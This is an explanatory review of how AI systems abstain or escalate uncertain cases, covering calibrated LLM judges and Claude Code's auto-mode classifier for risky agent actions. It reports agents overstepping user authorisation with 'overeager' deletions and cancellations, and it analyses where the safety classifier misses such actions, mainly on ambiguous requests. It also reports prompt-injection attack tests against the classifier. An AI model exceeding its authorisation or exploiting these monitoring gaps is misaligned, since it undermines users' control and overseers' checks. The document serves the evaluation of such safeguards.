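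Applying the threshold outside the model helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule themselves to each model's stated confidence, average scores on a very hard exam, at penalties of 10 and above, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models still scored below the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was so inflated that even the correct rule allowed too many wrong answers.

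Mistakes matter more when a model acts through tools than when it answers exam questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, while the other contains a single reason to stop and refuse or ask. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. The two best models each got both tasks right in just under 60% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have and stopped on 65.4% of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 76.5% and stopped on 79.0%.

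Under the act-or-ask rule, an agent should stop more readily when a mistake would be more serious, but these agents did not. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. When the reason to stop came up partway through the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

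Precision matters too, since an agent can ask useless questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 coding and database tasks and let the agent question a simulated colleague. On the database tasks, recall (the share of missing facts the agent asked about) was 23% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for Claude Opus 4.6, and both had a precision of 54%. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to a recall of 35% and a precision of 26%, so good judgement about when to ask in one domain did not guarantee it in another. The four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing ones.

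Newer models have improved on this benchmark. The best frontier model Trinh and colleagues tested scored 57.5% on their combined measure of precision and recall. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 now leads with 79.67, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. Training with a reward based on the combined measure also improved a 32-billion-parameter model, and the gains carried over from one domain to the other.

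Another remedy is to use models that return a probability instead of a decision, so that the operator can choose the threshold. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares four such "decision models" with ordinary language models on legal questions where sometimes none of the offered court holdings is right. The operator of an ordinary model has to accept its one pair of error rates, while the operator of a decision model can lower one rate by letting the other rise. The decision models did not do better at every threshold, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary model, recognised 62.2% of the questions with no right answer and wrongly abstained on 4.2% of the rest. The decision model pplx-decider recognised 57.7% when its threshold was set to give the same 4.2% rate of wrong abstentions.

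## An automated judge that passes on the cases it doubts

An operator who can see a model's confidence still has to choose the threshold below which the model passes on a case. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold so that, with a known probability, the error rate among the cases the system decides stays under a chosen limit.

The system is an automated judge, a language model that takes a question and two answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots when human comparisons would cost too much. If the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system sends the pair to a stronger model, and it abstains if the strongest model's confidence is also too low. A positive case here is a pair on which the judge's verdict would differ from the human choice. As in any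 selective prediction, a stricter threshold lowers the error rate among decided cases but also lowers coverage.

### Simulated annotators

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to its preferred answer, and another is the number it states when asked how confident it is. Both were far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo matched the human choice on 72% of pairs, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.22 by either measure. Its stated confidence barely separated verdicts that matched the human choice from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is random guessing.

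Jung and colleagues replace these measures with "simulated annotators". They prompt the judge five times, each time showing it five examples of a different person's choices between pairs of answers and asking it to predict that person's choice on the new pair. They average the five probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average becomes the verdict, and its average becomes the confidence. If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.68, whereas the first run alone would have given 0.95.

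This lowered GPT-4-turbo's ECE on AlpacaEval to 0.095 and raised its AUROC to 0.72, compared with 0.64 using the model's own probability. The ECE of Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, fell from 0.37 to 0.075.

It is less clear whether simulating people causes the improvement. As a control, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same kind of examples with random labels. On AlpacaEval, the ECE still fell to 0.113 and the AUROC rose to 0.71, which is most of the improvement. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, random labels gave about three quarters of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in AUROC. Averaging over several prompts probably accounts for most of the calibration gain, while real labels sometimes help the judge rank its verdicts. Ranking matters more here because the next step uses only the order of the scores.

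### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Let $f(x)$ be the judge's verdict on pair $x$, $c(x)$ its confidence and $\lambda$ the threshold. The operator sets two numbers, a tolerated disagreement rate $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The guarantee is that

$$P\bigl(f(x)=y_{\text{human}}\mid c(x)\ge\lambda\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The human label $y_{\text{human}}$ is the majority choice where several people labelled the pair. The first probability is over new pairs, and the second is over the calibration set, the human-labelled pairs used to choose $\lambda$. With both numbers at 10%, an operator who repeated the whole procedure with fresh calibration sets would end up with more than 10% disagreement at most one time in ten.

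To test a threshold, the procedure takes the $n$ calibration pairs whose confidence reaches it and counts the $k$ pairs on which judge and humans disagree. The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the procedure uses an upper bound instead:

$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\{R: P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}.$$

The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer disagreements is at least $\delta$. The threshold passes if the bound is no higher than $\alpha$. For example, with $\delta=10\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, a threshold with five disagreements in 100 pairs passes because its bound is 9.1%, but a threshold with six fails.

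Each bad threshold has up to a 10% chance of passing the test by luck, so an operator who tests 40 thresholds and keeps the passing one with the highest coverage is likely to pick a bad one that passed by luck. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which makes every test much harder to pass.

Jung and colleagues avoid that problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order. They start with the strictest, work downwards and stop at the first failure. The search can end at a bad threshold only if the first bad one tested passes, and the chance of that single mistake is at most $\delta$.

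The full system uses three judges in sequence: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The procedure calibrates each judge on the pairs that the earlier ones passed on, and allows each a failure probability of $\delta/3$. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if all three do.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the search assumes agreement rises with confidence. Their plots for GPT-4, which include 500 further AlpacaEval pairs, show that agreement does not always rise, even with simulated annotators. This affects coverage more than safety, because the argument for stopping at the first failure holds whether or not agreement rises steadily. A dip in agreement makes the search stop early and leaves more pairs undecided. The dip would threaten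 the guarantee if the search continued past a failure. Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank the judge's verdicts, and report that their version meets its targets more often.

### What a guarantee costs in labels

If the judge makes no mistakes on $n$ calibration cases, the bound simplifies to $1-\delta^{1/n}$. To claim an error rate below $\alpha$, the operator therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

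At 95% confidence, that means 59 cases without an error for a limit of 5%, and 299 for a limit of 1%. Every error raises the number:

| Errors observed | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Only cases above the threshold count towards these totals. If the judge is confident about 30% of cases, an operator needs about 200 labelled cases to get 59 usable ones. A Bonferroni correction for 40 thresholds would raise the number of usable cases needed from 59 to 131.

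The number of labelled cases needed rises steeply as the judge's error rate approaches the limit. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, an operator needs about 80 cases if the observed rate is 5%, and about 400 if it is 8%. Very low limits require many cases even if the judge makes no errors. An operator who can tolerate one error in 1,000 has to label 2,995 decided cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the judge meets that limit.

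### Agreement, coverage and savings

The main experiments used TL;DR and ChatArena, a set of about 5,200 comparisons between chatbot answers to real users' questions. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ at 10%, used 500 pairs for calibration and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table uses figures from *Trust or Escalate* to show average agreement and coverage at each target.

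| Target agreement | TL;DR agreement | TL;DR coverage | ChatArena agreement | ChatArena coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% | 73.3% | 100% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 86.1% | 67.6% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 48.1% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% | not tested | not tested |

On TL;DR, raising the target from 90% to 95% halved the disagreement rate and nearly halved the coverage. Auto-J, a smaller test set that also allows ties, was harder. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of the Auto-J pairs, and the system had to leave 57.4% of them undecided to reach a target of 80%.

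The next table compares the system with simpler methods at a target of 90% on TL;DR and 85% on ChatArena. "Success" is the share of the 1,000 runs that met the target.

| Method | TL;DR coverage | TL;DR success | ChatArena coverage | ChatArena success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every pair | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with the target as threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
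| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second method assumes GPT-4's confidence is accurate, and its near-total failure on ChatArena shows how inflated that confidence was. The third picks the lowest threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit. It succeeds only about half the time because an estimate right at the limit is too low about as often as it is too high. The guaranteed system has 2 points less coverage than the third method on TL;DR and 2 points more on ChatArena. Its failures were also mild, with 88.6% agreement in the worst of the 1,000 runs on TL;DR.

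The savings depend on the configuration and the baseline. At a target of 80% on ChatArena, the system cost 21.5% as much as sending every pair to GPT-4 once and decided 77.6% of the pairs, so each decided pair cost 28% as much as a GPT-4 call. A version without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much as the same baseline and decided 68.3%. Both versions used a cheap configuration with one simulated annotator. At a target of 85%, five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per pair, while one simulated annotator cost 0.66 times as much and reduced coverage by only 2.3 points. Jung and colleagues claim a 40% saving for all versions, but they compare the five-annotator version with five GPT-4 runs per pair. None of these figures include the 500 human labels or the work of judging the undecided pairs.

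The undecided pairs are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each of 600 ChatArena pairs and measured the average share who sided with the majority. It was 90% for pairs the system decided and 82% for pairs it didn't. Annotators choosing at random would score between 69% and 75%, so 82% is not high. If only one person labels an undecided pair, the next person may therefore dispute the label.

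### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits only the share of decided cases that are wrong, which in a confusion matrix is the misses divided by all the cases not escalated. It does not limit false alarms. Suppose a judge would be wrong on 220 of 1,000 pairs, and that it decides 600 pairs and gets 60 of them wrong. It is right on 90% of the pairs it decides, so it meets a 90% target. The 400 pairs it escalates include 160 of the 220 it would have got wrong, a recall of 73%. The other 240 are false alarms, which it would have judged correctly.

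Like precision, this error rate depends on the base rate. If the questions get harder and the judge would be wrong on 440 pairs in 1,000, the same recall and false-positive rate give 120 errors among the 508 pairs it decides. The error rate rises from 10% to 24% with the threshold unchanged.

Jung and colleagues tested one change of this kind by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs. At a target of 90%, coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%, a loss of about a third, though they describe it as small. The test was also mild because the questions still came from the same website. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites more recent work on language models where guarantees of this type failed when the data changed, unless someone verified them again on the new data.

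Even data from the right source can break the guarantee if the cases are not independent. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that decide whether an AI agent completed its task. Developers usually run many attempts at each task, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ attempts per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, $n$ attempts carry about as much information as

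$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. One of their datasets had 512 attempts at 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.80, which makes 512 attempts worth about 39.

A standard guarantee that treated those attempts as independent allowed the judge to decide 98% of them, with an error limit of 20%. Gan and colleagues then drew new samples of whole tasks from the same data. The error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, more than the 5% the guarantee allowed. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the standard method fails, since the method worked in all their simulations, including three designed to break it. Their alternative method tests each threshold on repeated samples of whole tasks. It did well in simulations with as few as 20 tasks, but it is approximate and lacks the standard method's exact guarantee. Methods with an exact guarantee for grouped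 data could not certify any cases on any of their seven datasets.

In their tests, using newer models as judges did not reliably solve the problem. Four of the six set-ups with frontier models could not certify anything on any dataset. With an error limit of 10%, the strongest reasoning model could safely reject 70% of attempts at tasks on live websites, but none of the attempts in a set of customer-service-style dialogues with tools. Recalibration cannot help because it keeps the scores in the same order.

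### Groups that do worse than the average

A system's overall error rate can stay within its limit even when the error rate for one group of cases is high. If a system gets 5% of 900 routine cases and 50% of 100 unusual cases wrong, its overall error rate is 9.5%, just within a limit of 10%.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this with small open models that could answer multiple-choice questions or abstain. When the mix of groups shifted, the error rate exceeded the limit set by a standard guarantee in up to 47% of trials. Their method sets a threshold for each group and uses a broader group's threshold where necessary. On a set of science questions, it eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 points. On a harder set, one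 of those two models abstained from every question.

Guaranteeing each group separately also requires more labels. With an error limit of 10% at 95% confidence, one group needs 29 decided cases without an error. Covering five groups at once with a Bonferroni correction raises that to 44 cases per group, or 459 if the limit is 1%. If a group is too small to ever provide that many, the operator can escalate all of its cases or admit that the guarantee does not cover it.

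### Agreement is not truth

Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with annotators, whose labels can be unreliable or wrong. In one of their examples, a user asked who "Nicola Tesla" was. One chatbot replied "A great electrical engineer". The other wrote a paragraph that called Tesla "she" and wrongly credited him with discovering alternating current. Every annotator chose the paragraph and so did Mistral-7B, so the pair counts as a success, and a better guarantee of agreement would not have caught the mistake.

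For questions with a checkable answer, an operator can calibrate against that answer instead. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that re-evaluates uncertain cases with retrieved evidence before it abstains. This method had higher coverage than abstaining straight away, and the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within its limit in every configuration tested. It needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and the paper leaves subjective judgements to future work.

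### When a person reads the confidence

In many systems the person who receives an escalated case also sees the model's confidence and has to decide how much weight to give it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that perfectly calibrated confidence may not be enough for that person to decide well, because the person has information that the model lacks.

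In an invented example, a system scores cases at 0.4 or 0.6, and a reviewer uses other evidence to decide which cases look suspicious. The reviewer suspects half of the cases scored 0.4 and three quarters of those scored 0.6. The table gives the share of cases that are positive.

| Score | Reviewer suspicious | Reviewer not suspicious | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 45% | 60% |

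The last column matches the scores exactly, so the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. But a suspicious reviewer who should act only above 70% has to act on the cases scored 0.4 and hold back on those scored 0.6. Few people would discover that rule, because people assume that a higher score means a higher risk.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence "human-aligned" when such reversals do not occur. A reviewer can then decide well by trusting the model more as its score rises. One way to achieve this alignment is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence. That requires a record of how confident reviewers were before they saw the score, which a log of final decisions does not contain.

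## Claude Code's classifier for risky actions

The systems described so far estimated how reliable their own predictions were. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead uses two models in its auto mode, which launched in March 2026. One model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer, and the other, a classifier, checks risky commands before they run. Before auto mode, users either approved nearly every action themselves or switched the checks off.

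A positive case here is an action that goes beyond what the user authorised. A block counts as an escalation, although most blocks go back to the agent and never reach a person.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Many actions skip the classifier, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent can read and search files, because that changes nothing, and it can use tools the user has approved in advance. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

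At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's mid-sized models. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it. This leaves the classifier with less information. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

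A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. An action runs if the filter passes it. If the filter flags it, the same model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action runs. The threshold is therefore set by a written instruction, and Anthropic has published no scores whose calibration could be checked.

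When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. Claude Code hands over to the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, which runs through the session. Automated runs may have no user to ask. In the March design, Claude Code ended such a run, but according to the documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action.

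### Why the reasoning stage cannot recover a miss

Let $r_1$ be the share of dangerous actions that the fast filter flags, and $f_1$ the share of harmless actions that it flags. Of the flagged actions, the reasoning stage keeps a share $r_2$ of the dangerous ones blocked and a share $f_2$ of the harmless ones. For the two stages together,

$$\text{recall}=r_1r_2\le r_1,\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=f_1f_2\le f_1.$$

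Neither rate can rise, because $r_2$ and $f_2$ are at most 1. The reasoning stage can release a harmless action that the filter flagged, but it never reviews a dangerous action that the filter passed. The whole system's miss rate therefore can't be lower than the filter's, however good the reasoning is. This is why Anthropic set the filter to flag too much.

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained "overeager" actions from real sessions in which the agent tried to help but went too far, and the third contained synthetic attempts to send confidential data out.

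| Test set | Cases | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real calls, the reasoning stage released about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also released 4% of the data-theft attempts and about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action.

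### How much 52 cases can show

A false-negative rate of 17% on 52 cases means 9 misses. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true rate were 9.4%, 52 cases would produce 4.9 misses on average with a standard deviation of 2.1, so 9 misses would be just inside the limit. At a true rate of 29.7% the average would be 15.4, and 9 would be just inside the limit on the other side. (This is the Wilson interval. The simpler textbook version, which puts $\hat p$ under the square root, is less reliable for small samples.)

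Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 220 positive cases. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 220,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many. Anthropic instead collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but only for generated attempts at one type of harm.

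The filter's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of the 52 cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. An average over repeated runs could produce 6.6%, but Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. The reasoning stage cannot reduce misses because of how the system is designed, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, because the reported rise from 6.6% to 17% comes from five or six actions.

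The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and there are two other reasons to suspect that the true miss rate is above 17%. Anthropic tuned the filter on the same overeager actions it used for the reported results, which tends to make those results look better. The collection also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

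### What a block is worth

Anthropic doesn't report how many real actions are dangerous, so calculating precision requires assuming a base rate. The table uses 1 in 1,000 and shows the expected results for 100,000 checked actions, 100 of them dangerous.

| Per 100,000 actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
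| Harmless actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five out of six blocks are false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of only 0.4%. The miss rate is uncertain but hardly affects this estimate, since precision would be 19% with a 9% miss rate and 15% with a 30% miss rate. The base rate matters far more. Precision is 68% if one action in 100 is dangerous and 2% if one in 10,000 is.

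The reasoning stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms here and adds about 10 misses. By the rule for setting thresholds, it is worth having unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. Deleting a production database could easily be 780 times worse than that, so the fast filter alone might be better for a few kinds of action. It would be a nuisance for everyday coding, because if false alarms occurred at random, the filter alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 for both stages.

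The number of actions a classifier blocks doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, included a block. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto could see the same figure even if every block were a mistake. Someone would have to label a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were mistakes.

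### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of the classifier. The classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, which seems incompatible with Anthropic's figure of 17%.

Their 128 tasks cover four kinds of system maintenance: cancelling jobs, cleaning up stored files, deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The requests vary in how specific they are, how much the action could affect and how high the stakes are. For each task, the researchers listed the items the agent was authorised to change and those it had to leave alone. An action was a positive case if it went beyond the authorised items. The agent, also running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task once and made 253 changes in all. The overall counts and published rates give the following split.

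| Actions | Correct blocks | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits inside the project (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The classifier never checked the 93 file edits, so the system missed every positive case among them by design. Those misses account for only 11 of the 64 percentage points between Anthropic's miss rate and this one. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the positive cases it did check. Chance can't explain the rest of the gap either, because 70.3% is far above 30%, the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's figure.

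Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, because Ji and colleagues deliberately left the limits of each request unclear. Anthropic had already warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it knows too little about the user's systems. Whether a particular job belongs to the user often depends on information in the tools' output, which the classifier doesn't receive. Changing the threshold can't help much when that evidence is missing, just as it couldn't help much with the confidently wrong predictions in Shaikh's simulation.

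The blocks carried almost no information about which actions were unauthorised. The system blocked 19.0% of the actions it should have stopped and 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Blocking a fifth of all actions at random would have done as well, and Cohen's kappa between the blocks and the reference labels is −0.01. Ji and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and two details in their paper weaken it. When the classifier blocked a legitimate restart, the agent often tried again, and each further block counted as another false alarm. On job cancellation, the classifier did much better than chance, catching 47% of the unauthorised actions with a false-positive rate of 10.5%.

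The system blocked both positive and negative cases more often in the high-risk versions of the tasks than in the low-risk versions. It still missed 74.7% of the positive cases, and its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of refusing them.

The labels are another source of doubt. A language model, Claude Opus, judged each action against the lists of authorised items, and a human check of 50 of its judgements gave a kappa of 0.82, with six disputed labels. When Ji and colleagues reversed those six, the miss rate fell only to 79.6%. Reversing six labels is a weak test, because six disputes in 50 would mean about 30 in 253. But even if 30 labels were wrong in whatever way most favours the classifier, the miss rate would still be 69%.

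Such a check shows how well the model judge applied the lists, but not whether the lists were right. In the job-cancellation tasks, the authorised items stay the same however vague the request is. A user who asks loosely for a clean-up might be content with more than the list allows, and two annotators could reasonably disagree about what the request authorises. Anthropic's 52 cases used a different standard, because a person had objected to the action or flagged it. People might not have objected to some of the actions that Ji and colleagues count as misses.

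Ji and colleagues warn against applying their 81% to ordinary use. They tested one model on artificial systems, and the 95% interval of 74% to 87% applies only to those tasks. They calculated the interval by resampling whole tasks, as Gan and colleagues did. The classifier has changed since April. Later versions block changes on a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named, and they stop the agent from deleting certain resources it didn't create. Both rules are relevant to the kind of case in this test, but Anthropic hasn't published how much they reduced the misses.

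### How many dangerous commands people catch

A classifier's miss rate is easier to judge when compared with the miss rate of the person it replaces. Anthropic developed auto mode because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

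Careful reviewers could also produce an approval rate that high. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but people may reject a plan because they prefer a different one. Only a test with known dangerous requests can measure what reviewers miss.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and both kinds of disagreement, which is enough to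 fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The sample size leaves an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points either way. Having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would have caught only 6 more commands, raising recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

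The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the drop could also arise because people who approve quickly get through more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firm randomized the timing of the switch.

The experiment measured only recall. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the harmless commands in the same sessions, so readers can't build a complete confusion matrix from the 89%. It also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the firm used. If the firm used only a few, the 1,053 trials are weaker evidence about the classifier than they seem, as were the repeated attempts at one task in the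 work of Gan and colleagues.

The testers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. A developer who maintains a live service might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. These effects could explain some of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier more. "Clearly dangerous" commands are easier to recognise than actions that a user's request almost covers, where the classifier made most of its errors in March. Nobody gave the testers the ambiguous tasks of Ji and colleagues, so it is unknown whether an attentive person would do better than the classifier on them. The result supports replacing habitual clicking with the classifier, but it provides little evidence about replacing careful review. In March, Anthropic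 called auto mode arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The low human catch rate also makes the handover to the user after repeated blocks less valuable, although requests that follow three blocks in a row are rarer than routine ones and may get more attention. Anthropic has published no figures on how often users approve an action at that point.

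### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

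In a separate two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's systems, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. At those rates, a 12% miss rate would fall to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to false alarms. If they rose, some of the gain may have come from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish attacks from safe actions.

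Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for each model would be below 0.4% at 95% confidence. But they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if the repeats always ended alike, the limit would be 4.1%. The test also provides almost no evidence about the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against these models without auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, which made an effect easier to measure. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 19.0% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with its automatic reviewer switched on.

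Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. In October it updated the announcement to extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. It added no new error rates and says the existing figures apply only to Claude Code.

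## Does agreement between annotators cap a classifier's accuracy?

The miss rates in the tests of Claude Code depended on reference labels that other annotators might have disputed. The rate at which annotators agree does not cap a classifier's score, although many researchers believe it does. If two annotators agree on 80% of cases, a classifier can still match their labels more than 80% of the time. Researchers who act on the mistaken belief waste effort. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings that researchers collected partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older sets, which could still have been useful.

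### The claim and its best case

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the source of the claim that agreement between annotators caps a classifier's performance. They quote six papers that state it, one of which calls it "generally agreed". None of the six cites a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still describes human annotations as a "clear upper bound on achievable performance".

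The best evidence for a ceiling comes from *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016). Annotators labelled over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. The researchers trained classifiers on the labels and scored both annotators and classifiers with the same version of Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises confusing negative with positive more than confusing either with neutral.

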